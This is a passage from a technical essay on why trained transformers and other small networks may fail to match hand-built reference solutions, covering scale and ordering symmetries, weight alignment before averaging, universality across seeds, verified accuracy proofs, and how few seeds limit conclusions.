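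| 1.5 | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At λ = 2, both original networks remove the error completely, but their average removes none of it. At λ = 1, the average happens to do better. For any two step sizes, averaging the two orders adds (a₁ − a₂)²λ²/4 to the factor, a term that grows with the difference between the steps and with the size of the inputs.

Training could produce unequal steps because they can achieve a smaller worst-case error than equal steps. If the eigenvalues lie between 0.5 and 2, a classical calculation with Chebyshev polynomials shows that steps of 0.56 and 1.39 have the smallest worst-case error of any pair. They leave at most 22% of the error in any direction, while the best pair of equal steps leaves up to 36%. These two steps can be taken in either order, and averaging the two orders gives two steps of 0.98, which can leave 90%.

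Swapping steps is closer to reordering hidden units than to a scale symmetry, but in a layer-by-layer comparison it looks like a mismatch in scale. With the steps from the table, the first layer's steps would seem three times too long and the second layer's three times too short. The β correction can't fix this because it works within each layer. Five different step sizes can be ordered in 120 ways. Sorting the steps of both networks before comparing them would remove the ambiguity.

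The swap also works for preconditioned steps if every layer uses the same preconditioner up to scale. Otherwise, the order generally matters, because the matrices no longer commute.

If each seed settles on its own order, a fixed reference would match some seeds and not others, which is what von Oswald and colleagues saw. However, their five-layer models do change the inputs, so the swap is no longer exact.

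### Shrunken inputs and longer steps

Suppose now that the first layer also transforms the inputs, and write g for Nγ. Two layers then multiply the error in the prediction by

(1 − a₁λ)(1 − a₂λ(1 − gλ)²).

The second factor differs from the first because the second layer receives the transformed inputs. Exchanging a₁ and a₂ now changes the function, but changing the second step size can offset a change in g. With g = 0.2 and λ = 1, the first layer shrinks the inputs to 0.8 of their size. The scores in the second layer are inner products of two shrunken inputs, so they fall to 0.8² = 0.64 of their previous size. To update the labels by the same amount as before, the second layer needs a step 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 times as long.

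This trade is only an approximate symmetry. Along a direction with λ = 0.5, the inputs shrink less, and the longer step makes the update 27% larger than without either change. With λ = 1.5, the update is 23% smaller. If there are many more examples than inputs, all the eigenvalues are close together and the trade is nearly exact. With ten examples of ten inputs each, as in most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, the eigenvalues vary widely.

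The effect builds up with depth. If every layer shrinks the inputs to 0.8 of their size, the fifth layer needs a step 1/0.8⁸ ≈ 6.0 times as long as it would with unchanged inputs. If every layer shrinks them to 0.9, the factor is only 2.3. Comparing the fifth layers of two such networks entry by entry would make them look very different, even though the networks do roughly the same thing.

Averaging these two networks does less harm. The averaged layers shrink the inputs to 0.85, so the fifth layer needs a factor of 3.7. The average of 6.0 and 2.3 is 4.1, which makes the fifth step about 13% too long. A different order of steps seems more likely than this trade to have caused the failed interpolation, though nobody appears to have checked either explanation on the trained five-layer models. One could check by starting the search for the ten GD++ values from those found in the trained network,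 so that the reference is more likely to end up with its steps in the same order.

Sharing weights removes both freedoms. A looped model has only one step size, so there is nothing to swap. It can't lengthen the second step to make up for shrunken inputs either, because that would also lengthen the first step, which acts on the original inputs.

A mismatch can also arise without a trade between layers. In the last layer, the −γ entries change the inputs after the network has finished using them, so they have no effect on the prediction, as Ahn and colleagues note about the third layer of their own networks. Only nine of the ten numbers in the five-layer GD++ reference can therefore affect the prediction. Training doesn't push the tenth toward any particular value, so comparing it with a reference is meaningless, though averaging it does no harm. In a looped model, the same entries also act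 in the earlier passes, so they do affect the prediction.

### Three layers compared by shape

The theory is weaker for several layers than for one. Ahn and colleagues consider Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ and a hidden w with covariance Σ⁻¹. They set the label entry of W_PV to 1 in every layer, which removes the free factor within each layer. In the simpler version, the other entries of W_PV are zero and each layer l has a free matrix A_l, which preconditions its gradient step. They prove in Theorem 3 that, among networks in which every A_l is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, there are some where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily close to zero.

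Theorem 4 extends this to networks that can also change the inputs. Each layer has a second matrix B_l in the input block of W_PV. The theorem shows that such points exist among networks where every A_l is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ and every B_l is a multiple of the identity. If Σ is the identity, these networks run GD++.

A vanishing gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, let alone the best one, and Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points. They therefore trained three-layer networks to see which weights training would reach. The five inputs had the unequal variances described earlier, along randomly rotated directions. Each task had 20 examples in the simpler version and 10 in the version with B_l. They ran each experiment five times, with a new rotation each time.

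The loss came close to zero in both versions, which suggests that these points may be the best ones after all. Dist, the measure that ignores the size of a matrix, fell towards zero when they compared each A_l with Σ⁻¹. When they compared it with the identity, Dist stayed roughly constant in the simpler version, so those networks were not running plain gradient descent. In the second version, the first two B_l also approached multiples of the identity. (The third has no effect on the loss.)

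This is compatible with the failure of von Oswald and colleagues to interpolate their five-layer models, because Dist does not depend on the factors in front of Σ⁻¹ and the identity, which can be swapped or traded off between layers. Two networks with their step sizes in opposite orders would both get a perfect score. The experiments therefore support the predicted shape of each layer's matrices but provide little evidence about whether the layers' scales fit together.

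Ahn and colleagues found that, in the version with B_l, the norm of A_l grew from the first layer to the third, so the network took small steps first and large steps last. They attribute this to the input transformations, which leave later layers with a better-conditioned problem. Shrinkage is another possible reason, since smaller inputs need larger steps to have the same effect. The trend was weaker in the simpler version, where the inputs stay the same. Steps can be swapped there, so every order is equally good and we would expect no trend. Something in the training may therefore favour small steps first.

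### One data scale for every layer

The trades so far involve pairs of numbers in different layers. In Zhang and Cao (2026), *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, all layers have one scale in common. The task is classification: each example has inputs xᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the network must return the weights θ of a linear classifier. Each example's token holds zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, and one further token holds the current estimate of θ. A layer of ordinary softmax attention makes the update

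θ ← θ + α Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ,

where the attention weights sᵢ are the softmax of the scores −β zᵢ·θ. Examples that the current θ classifies badly have a low zᵢ·θ and so get the most weight.

With β = 1, this is exactly one step of normalised gradient descent on the average of exp(−zᵢ·θ). "Normalised" here means dividing the gradient by the loss. The gradient is minus the average of zᵢ exp(−zᵢ·θ), and dividing it by the average of exp(−zᵢ·θ) turns the exponentials into softmax weights.

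Zhang and Cao show that with any other positive β, the layers still run this algorithm, but on inputs multiplied by β and with every layer's step size divided by β. Their β is the same in every layer. If each layer had its own β, successive layers would descend different losses, and the network as a whole would no longer run gradient descent on one dataset.

Changing β alone is not a parameter symmetry, because it changes the θ that the network returns. But a claim that the network runs normalised gradient descent is true for every β, so a test that requires β = 1 would reject networks for which the claim holds. Zhang and Cao proved that a single layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent on Gaussian inputs ends up with β close to 1 but not necessarily equal to it. They then apply this layer repeatedly, so β is the same in every pass.

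We can also derive a true scale symmetry for cases where only the direction of θ matters, as it does for a classifier. Multiplying the starting estimate and every α by some positive c, and dividing every β by c, leaves all the softmax scores unchanged and multiplies every estimate of θ by c. Rescaling a single layer doesn't work, because the next layer would receive an estimate of θ of the wrong size.

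Even with the scale fixed, Zhang and Cao allow half of the entries of W_KQ to take any value in this construction, because those entries multiply the part of each key that is zero for every example.

### The scale of the residual stream

Standard transformers have a similar network-wide symmetry, which follows from the way their layers read and write. In most current language models, each attention or feedforward layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the stream itself:

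h′ = h + W F(norm(h)).

Here h is a token's vector in the residual stream, W is the layer's output matrix (W_P or W_down), and F is everything the layer computes before applying W. LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result for h and ch if c is positive.

Suppose we multiply the embeddings and every output matrix in the network by c, along with any output biases. The first layer receives ch instead of h, but the normalised copy of its input is unchanged, so F is unchanged and the layer adds c times its old output. The stream is therefore c times its old value after the first layer, and by the same argument after every later layer. A final normalisation before the output scores removes the factor.

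Scaling one layer's output alone doesn't preserve the network's function. Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 1) and a layer adds (1, 3), which gives (4, 4). RMSNorm turns this into (1, 1), which the next layer receives. If only the layer's output doubles, the sum is (5, 7), and the next layer receives (0.82, 1.15). If the stream doubles too, the sum is (8, 8), and the next layer receives (1, 1) again.

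Position vectors added to the embeddings must also be multiplied by c. If the model reuses the embedding matrix to compute the output scores, as GPT-2 does, the gain and shift of the final normalisation must be divided by c.

The size of an output matrix therefore affects the function only relative to the sizes of the embeddings and the other output matrices. A suitable scale correction divides all of them by the same number, such as the norm of the embedding matrix. Dividing each output matrix by its own norm would overcorrect, because it would hide the difference between (4, 4) and (5, 7).

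This symmetry causes fewer problems for weight interpolation than the exchange between W_KQ and W_PV. Averaging a network with its rescaled copy gives another rescaled copy, with the factor (1 + c)/2, which computes the same function. The scale matters when the two networks differ by more than a rescaling. If one has a residual stream ten times as large as the other's, its embeddings and output matrices dominate the average, while the query, key and value matrices of both networks contribute equally.

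Other arrangements have other scale symmetries. The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, which removes its scale, so each stretch between two normalisations has its own free factor. That factor passes from the gain and shift of one normalisation through the layer to the next normalisation. In a linear self-attention network without normalisation, each layer multiplies three copies of the tokens together, so tokens c times as large produce an update c³ times as large. Every W_PV must then be divided by c² to keep the update in proportion to the tokens, and the final readout must be divided by c to keep the output unchanged. This symmetry requires learned embeddings, so it isn't available in the regression experiments where the tokens are the data.

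### Aligning networks before averaging them

Researchers who average two trained networks face the same problem but have no reference solution. They ask whether two training runs ended in the same low-loss region after accounting for parameter symmetries. They usually measure this with the loss barrier, which is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between two sets of weights exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments by Lim and colleagues in which removing permutation and scaling symmetries made networks more linearly connected.

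In a large model, one has to average the query, key, value and output matrices of attention layers separately, which only makes sense after removing their free invertible matrices. Averaging the products W_KQ and W_PV, as von Oswald and colleagues did, can fail in such a model because each head has a limited size. The average of two products of rank 64 can have rank 128, which does not fit into a head of size 64.

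Tran and colleagues, in their 2026 work on rotary positions, do this in two stages. First, they decide which head of one network corresponds to which head of the other, by comparing the heads' query-key and value-output products and choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. For each pair of heads, they then look for the invertible matrix U that brings the second head's queries and keys closest to the first's, by minimising

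‖W_Q − W_Q′U‖² + ‖W_K − W_K′U⁻ᵀ‖².

Here W_Q and W_K are the first head's matrices and W_Q′ and W_K′ are the second's, all written so that U acts from the right. The method starts with the best U that only rotates or reflects, then improves it by gradient descent. With rotary position embeddings, the problem splits into a small one for each coordinate pair. The method treats values and outputs the same way, and uses an existing permutation technique for the feedforward layers.

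To test the method, they re-initialised the first attention layer in six-layer image and text models with four heads per layer, then retrained only that layer. For the versions without rotary position embeddings, the table gives the loss barrier as a percentage of the barrier left by averaging the weights directly.

| Dataset | Heads paired only | Plus rotation or reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
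| CIFAR-10 (images) | 78% | 10% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 75% | 11% | 8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91% | 16% | 10% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 62% | 11% | 7% |

Pairing the heads was not enough, and most of the improvement came from rotations and reflections, which can't correct scale. The last step can correct scale, but it removed only a few more percentage points. Two runs of the same training recipe therefore seem to differ mainly in how their heads are oriented, and less in how they divide scale between queries and keys. This is weak evidence that scale matters little in comparisons with a hand-built reference solution, because that solution's scale doesn't come from a training recipe.

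The experiment also leaves out interactions between layers, because the frozen layers give both networks the same scale and coordinates for the residual stream. When Tran and colleagues ran the harder test of re-initialising and training the whole model, they found linear mode connectivity only on small datasets. A barrier remained on ImageNet and three large text datasets, even though they tried many pairings of heads and many seeds.

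Part of the reason may be that their method aligns attention heads and feedforward units but not the residual stream as a whole. Tran and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Theus and colleagues that rotates the residual stream of one network to match the other's. This method is exact only for models with RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector by a number that depends only on its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation generally changes, so models with LayerNorm must first be converted to another form. According to Tran and colleagues, the method works with the query-key and value-output products and doesn't align the matrices inside them.

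A remaining barrier therefore doesn't prove that two large models have learned different solutions. Some symmetries across layers may still be unknown, and Tran and colleagues point out that even with a full list, researchers would have no general way to confirm that an alignment method had found the best match.

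## Whether a match holds across random seeds and tasks

Averaging the trained five-layer models with their reference solution worked for some random seeds but not for others. The failures could have at least three causes. Training may have stopped before the network reached the solution, the network may have reached it in a form that the scale correction doesn't account for, or the network may have learned a different algorithm. Only the third would count against the claim about what such networks learn.

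### Telling the failures apart

The loss on new data shows whether training has finished. If that loss is still above the reference solution's, the weights aren't ready to be compared.

If the losses agree, the next step is to compare outputs on many inputs, including unusual ones. No scale correction can make the weights of two networks match if their outputs clearly differ. If the outputs agree everywhere but the weights don't, the correction has probably missed a symmetry, or the comparison includes weights that don't affect the outputs.

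| What went wrong | Loss on new data | Outputs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hasn't finished | Higher than the reference | Differ | Train longer |
| The scale correction is too simple | Same | Agree on every input | Correct for more symmetries |
| The network runs another algorithm | Often the same | Usually differ on some inputs | Write a second reference solution |

"Usually" is needed because two different algorithms can compute exactly the same function, as the two ways of sorting a list do. The outputs to compare are the raw numbers that a network returns, because two networks can pick the right answer every time and still give very different scores to the wrong ones.

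The five-layer models' predictions nearly matched those of GD++, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain why interpolation failed. Gradient steps in a different order could explain it.

### Training that stalls

Unfinished training was a problem even for the single layer. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear self-attention layer with one head from 10 random seeds. With some seeds, the loss barely moved for a long time, then suddenly dropped to the loss of one gradient step. For such a seed, a researcher comparing the weights would report a failure before the drop and a match after it.

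When they gave the layer a second head, training became fast and reliable. They don't explain why, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. The layer's output depends on a product of entries from four matrices. If all four entries start at a small size u, the gradient for each is proportional to u³, and plain gradient descent needs a time proportional to 1/u² to escape from the neighbourhood of zero. Halving the starting size makes the wait four times as long, so small differences between seeds can become large differences in training time. A second head is a second chance of a good start. (Adam rescales the gradients, so the factor of four won't hold exactly in these experiments.)

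The second head makes the weights harder to compare, though. Suppose the reference layer has the product diag(−0.44, −0.44) between the input block of W_KQ and the last entry of W_PV. Two heads could produce the same total with input blocks diag(1.5, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1.5) and a last entry of −0.22 in both. On its own, each head looks like a layer with unequal steps for the two inputs, but their products sum to exactly the reference. With linear attention, one therefore has to add up the heads' contributions before comparing the result with the reference.

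Training loss can also be misleading when the tasks repeat. Von Oswald and colleagues trained an attention layer followed by a feedforward network on a fixed set of 8,192 tasks, with a carefully tuned learning rate and batch size. The loss on new tasks rose sharply, then suddenly fell almost to the loss of gradient descent, a pattern of late generalisation called grokking. If training had stopped when the loss on the training tasks was already low, the network would not yet have learned the general method.

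Models with more than two layers became unstable in training as they approached the performance of gradient descent, so the researchers limited all token values to between −10 and 10 to stabilise it. They suspect that the best step sizes are already close to those at which gradient descent diverges.

### Fifty networks that compose permutations

For the single linear layer, the theory allows only one best solution, apart from differences in scale and in entries that have no effect. Training runs with different seeds should therefore all end at that solution. Many tasks have several good solutions, and the seed can then determine which one a network learns.

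Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied such a task in *A Toy Model of Universality*. There are 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. The network receives two of them, a and b, and must identify their composition, ab, which is the permutation that results from applying one after the other. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units and returns a score for each of the 120 possible answers.

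The proposed algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their composition. The network turns a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. If c is correct, abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so its matrix has the largest possible trace.

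In the four-dimensional "standard" representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place minus one. The correct answer leaves all five objects in place and scores 5 − 1 = 4, while an answer that is wrong by one swap leaves three in place and scores 2. The one-dimensional "sign" representation is +1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, so it can rule out half of the answers but can't distinguish among the other 60.

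The main network that Chughtai and colleagues examined used these two representations. Of its 128 hidden units, 119 handled the standard representation, seven handled the sign representation and two were always off. The traces of the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 from random guessing. Removing the sign representation raised it to only 0.0009.

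They then trained the same architecture from 50 seeds. The group has six basic representations, with one, four, four, five, five and six dimensions, besides a trivial one that is the same for every permutation. Most often a network learned two of them, typically the one-dimensional sign representation and the four-dimensional standard one, but some learned more. Other networks learned a five-dimensional representation or the second four-dimensional one, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The order in which networks learned the representations also varied.

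A reference solution built from the standard representation would fail to match a network that uses a five-dimensional one. Rescaling can't help, because the traces of two different basic representations are uncorrelated over all inputs and answers. Two networks could therefore be right on all 14,400 inputs while their scores had a correlation of zero.

A claim about a network's general method could hold across random seeds even if a claim about its particular weights does not. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups (sets of operations that can be composed, such as rotations or permutations), with two architectures and four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks use group representations and traces, but that which representations a given network uses is somewhat arbitrary. They call this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network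 would learn the same components.

Networks learned the second four-dimensional representation less often than the standard one, even though it separates right from wrong answers better. Both give the correct answer a score of 4, but the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1 with the second representation and 2 with the standard one. A later analysis suggests this is because a complete circuit needs at least 25 hidden units for the standard representation and at least 100 for the second.

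### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is the simplest case of the same task. To add two numbers modulo 113, one can place the numbers 0 to 112 evenly around a circle and add their angles. Each representation has a different frequency k, which puts the number a at the angle 2πka/113. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and because 113 is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other. The full addition table therefore favours none of them, so which ones a network uses must depend on the seed and the choice of training examples. For a network that uses five frequencies, there are about 3.8 million possible sets.

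Chughtai and colleagues describe networks that use the sines and cosines of two angles, ωa and ωb, to compute the sine and cosine of their sum, where ω = 2πk/113. Each possible answer c then gets a score proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

One could also reach the correct sum by averaging instead of multiplying. The midpoint between the points for a and b lies in the direction of ω(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. Doubling its angle gives ω(a + b) in both cases. But the midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so a network that kept this length would score the answers in proportion to

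|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

Both methods favour the same answer and could use the same circular arrangement of the numbers, but they differ in how strongly they favour that answer. At k = 1, the averaging method would give the correct answer for 56 + 0 only 1.4% of the score it gives the correct answer for 0 + 0, while the multiplying method would give both the same score. Plotting the correct answer's score against a − b would therefore distinguish the two methods, but looking only at the embeddings or the accuracy would not.

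### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm a network uses, even when studying a single kind of network. Stander and colleagues studied the permutation networks of Chughtai and colleagues and proposed that each hidden unit rules out certain wrong answers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that both teams described individual units correctly but didn't explain how the units combine.

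Their own explanation for the standard representation starts from five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which every permutation merely rearranges. There is one hidden unit for each pair (b, b′) of these vectors, 25 in all. Writing ρ(x) for the matrix of the permutation x, the unit for (b, b′) computes

ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

from the inputs x and y, where a is now a fixed vector shared by all the units. It then adds this number, multiplied by −bᵀρ(z)b′, to the score of each answer z.

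Because the matrices only rearrange the five vectors, one can relabel the vectors in the sum over all pairs without changing the total. After relabelling, the score of z becomes

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity for the correct answer. At the identity, the pairs with b = b′ would lower the score most, but their ReLU is zero. For vectors of length 1, an answer that differs from the correct one by a swap of objects i and j scores 1.25 · |aᵀbᵢ − aᵀbⱼ| lower. So the correct answer scores higher than every such answer as long as a has a different inner product with each of the five vectors.

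An exact version of this circuit wins by the same margin on every input, so checking one input is enough to check all 14,400. Wu and colleagues use this to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network:

1. From the trained weights and the explanation, build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its correct answer beats every wrong one.
3. For each input, calculate an upper limit on how much the difference between the trained and idealised scores could reduce that margin.
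4. Count the inputs for which the margin exceeds this limit.

For example, if the idealised network scores the correct answer 3 points above the next-best answer, and the differences can reduce that margin by at most 2, the trained network must still score the correct answer at least 1 point higher. If the differences could reduce the margin by 4, that input isn't counted as correct in the proof, even though the trained network may get it right.

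Wu and colleagues applied this proof method to 100 networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks' mean accuracy across all inputs was 100%. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took 0.61 seconds on average, compared with 2.01 seconds for testing every input. The time matters because a proof that tested every input would need no explanation of how the network works.

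For most of the other networks, the guarantee was 0%. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 38 of the 100 didn't fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varied from unit to unit. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In others, some of the pairs were missing. The first group shows that the categories of failure can overlap, since a run may end with a different circuit because training got stuck.

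The remaining 17 networks have neither a guarantee of 95% nor a known departure from the explanation. A low guarantee can come from a loose estimate in the proof as well as from a wrong explanation. The proposal by Stander and colleagues gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks, although every network had the property they had observed in individual units. A high guarantee is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it.

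The conference version, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025), presents the explanation more cautiously, as a step towards unifying the earlier ones. It also reports guarantees for two other groups.

### Why the proof needs no scale correction

The proof compares each network with an idealised version of itself, so the network doesn't have to match the scale of any outside set of weights. If one network's hidden units have incoming weights ten times as large as another's and outgoing weights a tenth as large, its idealised version can be scaled the same way.

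The quantities in the proof are also differences between scores, which a scale symmetry leaves unchanged. Multiplying all the scores by 10 isn't a parameter symmetry, but even that would turn a margin of 3 and a limit of 2 into 30 and 20, so the input would still count. A crude estimate of the limit might give a looser result at some scales than at others, but the guarantee would remain true.

Duplicate units cause no trouble for the proof either, because it depends only on the sum of their contributions. Wu and colleagues often found several units for the same pair (b, b′), with contributions that added up to the same total for every pair. Comparing such a network with a reference solution of 25 units would require first deciding which units belong together.

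All this requires a finite list of inputs and a clear definition of a correct answer. For regression with real-valued inputs, one would have to choose a range of inputs and prove a limit on the error instead of counting correct answers.

### Learning to predict rewards

The closest parallel to the regression experiments comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay.

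A standard method for this is temporal-difference learning. Let φ be the list of features that describes a state and w·φ the current estimate of its value. After the agent moves to a state with features φ′ and receives a reward R, the method changes w by

α (R + γw·φ′ − w·φ) φ,

where α is the step size. The expression in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The method isn't gradient descent on the squared gap, because it ignores how changing w also changes the estimate for the next state. A method that takes this into account, called residual gradient, would multiply by φ − γφ′ instead of φ.

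Each token holds φ, γφ′ and R. The query holds the features of the state in question and zeros. In the reference solution, W_PV has a 1 in its last diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. W_KQ has −I in its top left block, I in the block next to it and zeros elsewhere. For n examples, a layer of linear self-attention with these matrices, divided by n, adds

(1/n) Σⱼ Rⱼ φⱼ·(γφ′ − φ)

to the reward slot of each example. If w starts at zero, one step of size 1 gives w = (1/n) Σⱼ Rⱼφⱼ, so the slot now holds R + γw·φ′ − w·φ. This is the gap that the next layer needs for its own step. The query's slot holds −w·φ, and reversing the sign gives the estimate.

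With one layer, the I block has no effect on the prediction, because it multiplies the part of the query that is zero. Wang and colleagues list a second reference solution without that block, and their one-layer models converged to it. Models that applied the same layer two, three or four times converged to the full version. A researcher who used the full version for every depth would have concluded that one-layer models fail.

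The main experiment applied the same layer three times and was repeated with 30 random seeds. Each run trained on 4,000 randomly generated tasks with ten states and four features per state. No entry of the matrices was fixed in advance. The researchers report that the learned matrices closely match the reference solution, and support this with plots of the matrices and of their entries during training.

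Before plotting, they divided each matrix by its largest absolute entry. If both matrices had the opposite sign from the reference, they reversed both signs. Dividing the matrices by separate numbers hides the step size, as scaling both to unit norm does. This is reasonable for their claim, which allows any step size. They also compared the estimates themselves with those of temporal-difference learning at its best step size, and the difference approached zero during training.

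Dividing W_PV by its largest entry makes its last entry exactly 1 or −1 whenever that entry is the largest, whatever its original size. The condition is stricter for W_KQ, where the researchers plot the trace of the top left block, which should be −4 for four features. Since no entry can exceed 1 in size after the division, a trace of −4 requires all four diagonal entries to be −1. Small errors always move the trace towards zero. For example, entries of −1.9, −2.1, −2 and −2 give a trace of −3.81, although their average is exactly −2.

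The remaining entries appear only as an average of their absolute values, which stayed near zero. W_KQ has 73 of them, so one stray entry of 0.7 would raise the average by just 0.01. The pictures of the full matrices are a better check for such entries.

When Wang and colleagues gave each of three layers its own weights, the estimates again came close to temporal-difference learning, but the weights matched less well. The first layer looked like the reference solution, while the I block faded in deeper layers. They speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles. The fading in the last layer has a simpler explanation. The I block there can't affect the prediction, for the same reason as in a one-layer model, so producing it wouldn't reduce the training loss. The fading in the middle layer needs another explanation, because the gaps computed there affect the last step.

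For a single layer, they prove that once the matrices take a certain form during training, they keep it, provided the updates are averaged over all the data. But that form includes the first step of both temporal-difference learning and the residual gradient method, so it takes the experiments to show which one training reaches.

The result also depends on the tasks. The researchers did not see temporal-difference learning emerge when the features or the transitions between states were the same in every task. It did emerge in tasks based on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart. With softmax attention, the estimates stayed close to those of temporal-difference learning but responded less similarly to changes in the query's features. The responses became more similar again in tasks where the true values were a linear function of the features.

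### How much a few seeds can show

Suppose all five runs in an experiment match the reference solution. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is p⁵. For p = 0.55 this is 5%, so a true success rate as low as 55% is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. The table gives the lowest compatible rate for other numbers of runs.

| Runs, all successful | Lowest compatible success rate |
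|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 299 | 99% |

Von Oswald and colleagues used five seeds for their main single-layer comparison. Five successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly half. The theorems about the best single layer make such a high rate much less likely among runs that reach the lowest loss, but deeper models have no comparable guarantee.

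The same calculation applies to outcomes that were not observed. None of the 50 networks in Chughtai and colleagues' study learned the six-dimensional representation, but it could still appear in up to 6% of runs. If an alternative solution appears in one run out of ten, an experiment with five seeds will miss it 59% of the time.

Mixed results also leave the true success rate uncertain. The method of Wu and colleagues succeeded in 45 of 100 networks, so its true rate could be from about 35% to 55%. If the rate is 45%, someone who trained only five such networks would have a 2% chance of seeing five successes and a 5% chance of seeing none. In the remaining 93% of cases, they would report that the explanation works for "some seeds".

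These figures assume that the researcher counts every run, including those that stalled. They also apply only to repetitions of the same training recipe, so thirty seeds can't show what would happen with another learning rate or a different set of tasks. The tasks can matter a lot, as temporal-difference learning did not emerge with fixed features.

### What averages over seeds can hide

In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, the explanation worked very well for some networks and not at all for others. About half had a guarantee near 100%, and most of the others had 0%. Almost none were near the average of 51%, which could be misread to mean that the explanation was half right for every network.

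Averaging weights across runs can mislead, because the average of two good solutions may not be a solution. For instance, equivalent linear layers with opposite signs cancel out, so Wang and colleagues had to reverse some signs so that they matched before averaging their 30 runs. Averaging can also hide a pattern that is clear in each network. If each of many modular addition networks used five of the 56 frequencies, the average strength of every frequency would be about the same, and the average would not show that each network uses only a few.

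Loss curves have the same problem. Suppose the loss in each of ten runs drops suddenly from 1 to 0.5, but at a different time in each. The average curve then falls in ten small steps and looks like gradual learning, which none of the runs showed.

Error bars may not show this. Many plots use the standard error, which measures how precisely the average is known and shrinks as the number of runs grows. If 27 runs give a scaled entry of 1 and three give 0, the average is 0.9 and the standard error is about 0.06. The shaded band would extend from about 0.84 to 0.96 and contain none of the 30 runs.

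Correcting and classifying each run before averaging is safer. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, plot the average development of each representation over their 50 seeds, but also count how many networks learned each one. With only five or ten runs, a figure can show every run.

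## Gradients, norms and other evidence that rescaling changes

Besides comparing weights with a reference solution, researchers cite large weights, large gradients or a flat loss around the trained solution as evidence of what a network has learned. To test any such evidence, they can rescale the network with a scale symmetry, check that its outputs are unchanged, and compute the evidence again. If the result changes, the evidence depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled.

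The size of a query matrix fails this test because doubling that matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the attention scores unchanged. A rule that treats the smallest weights as the least important fails for the same reason. Gradients also depend on scale, even though they measure how the loss responds to a change.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose we multiply W_Q by c and divide W_K by c. Adding a small matrix δ to the new query matrix then has the same effect as adding δ/c to the old one, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the query matrix is 1/c times what it was. Adding δ to the new key matrix has the same effect as adding cδ to the old one, so the key gradient is c times what it was.

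For example, let W_Q = 1 and W_K = 2 be single numbers, and let the loss be ½(W_Q W_K − 3)². The gradient is (2 − 3)·2 = −2 for the query weight and (2 − 3)·1 = −1 for the key weight. Rescaling with c = 2 changes the weights to 2 and 1. Their product is still 2, but the gradients are now −1 and −2. Someone who judged importance by gradient magnitude would choose the query weight before rescaling and the key weight after.

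In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim proves that whole attention heads have the same problem. Suppose a head's score combines the gradient norms g_Q and g_K of its query and key matrices. Rescaling that head by c changes the score to

√(g_Q²/c² + c²g_K²).

A head's score can't fall below √(2g_Q g_K), but it has no upper limit. Each head has its own c, so if all the gradients are nonzero, we can raise every score above the largest of these minimums and rank the heads in any order.

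Rescaling leaves some gradient measures unchanged. The gradient with respect to the network's input is one, because it depends only on the function the network computes. The norm of a weight matrix multiplied by the norm of its gradient also stays the same, because scaling the matrix by c scales its gradient by 1/c.

### Flatness of the loss

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Researchers have used flatness to explain why some networks do well on new data. In a 2017 paper, Dinh and colleagues challenged such explanations by rescaling networks. Kim credits that paper with the gradient rule above.

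A network with weights u and w computes uwx from the input x, and its loss is (uw − 1)². Setting (u, w) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same function and a loss of zero. Adding 0.1 to w raises the loss to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second. The second minimum looks far sharper, but both networks do equally well on any new data.

Measuring changes as percentages avoids the problem here. Increasing w by 10% raises the loss to 0.01 in both cases.

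### The test applied to trained models

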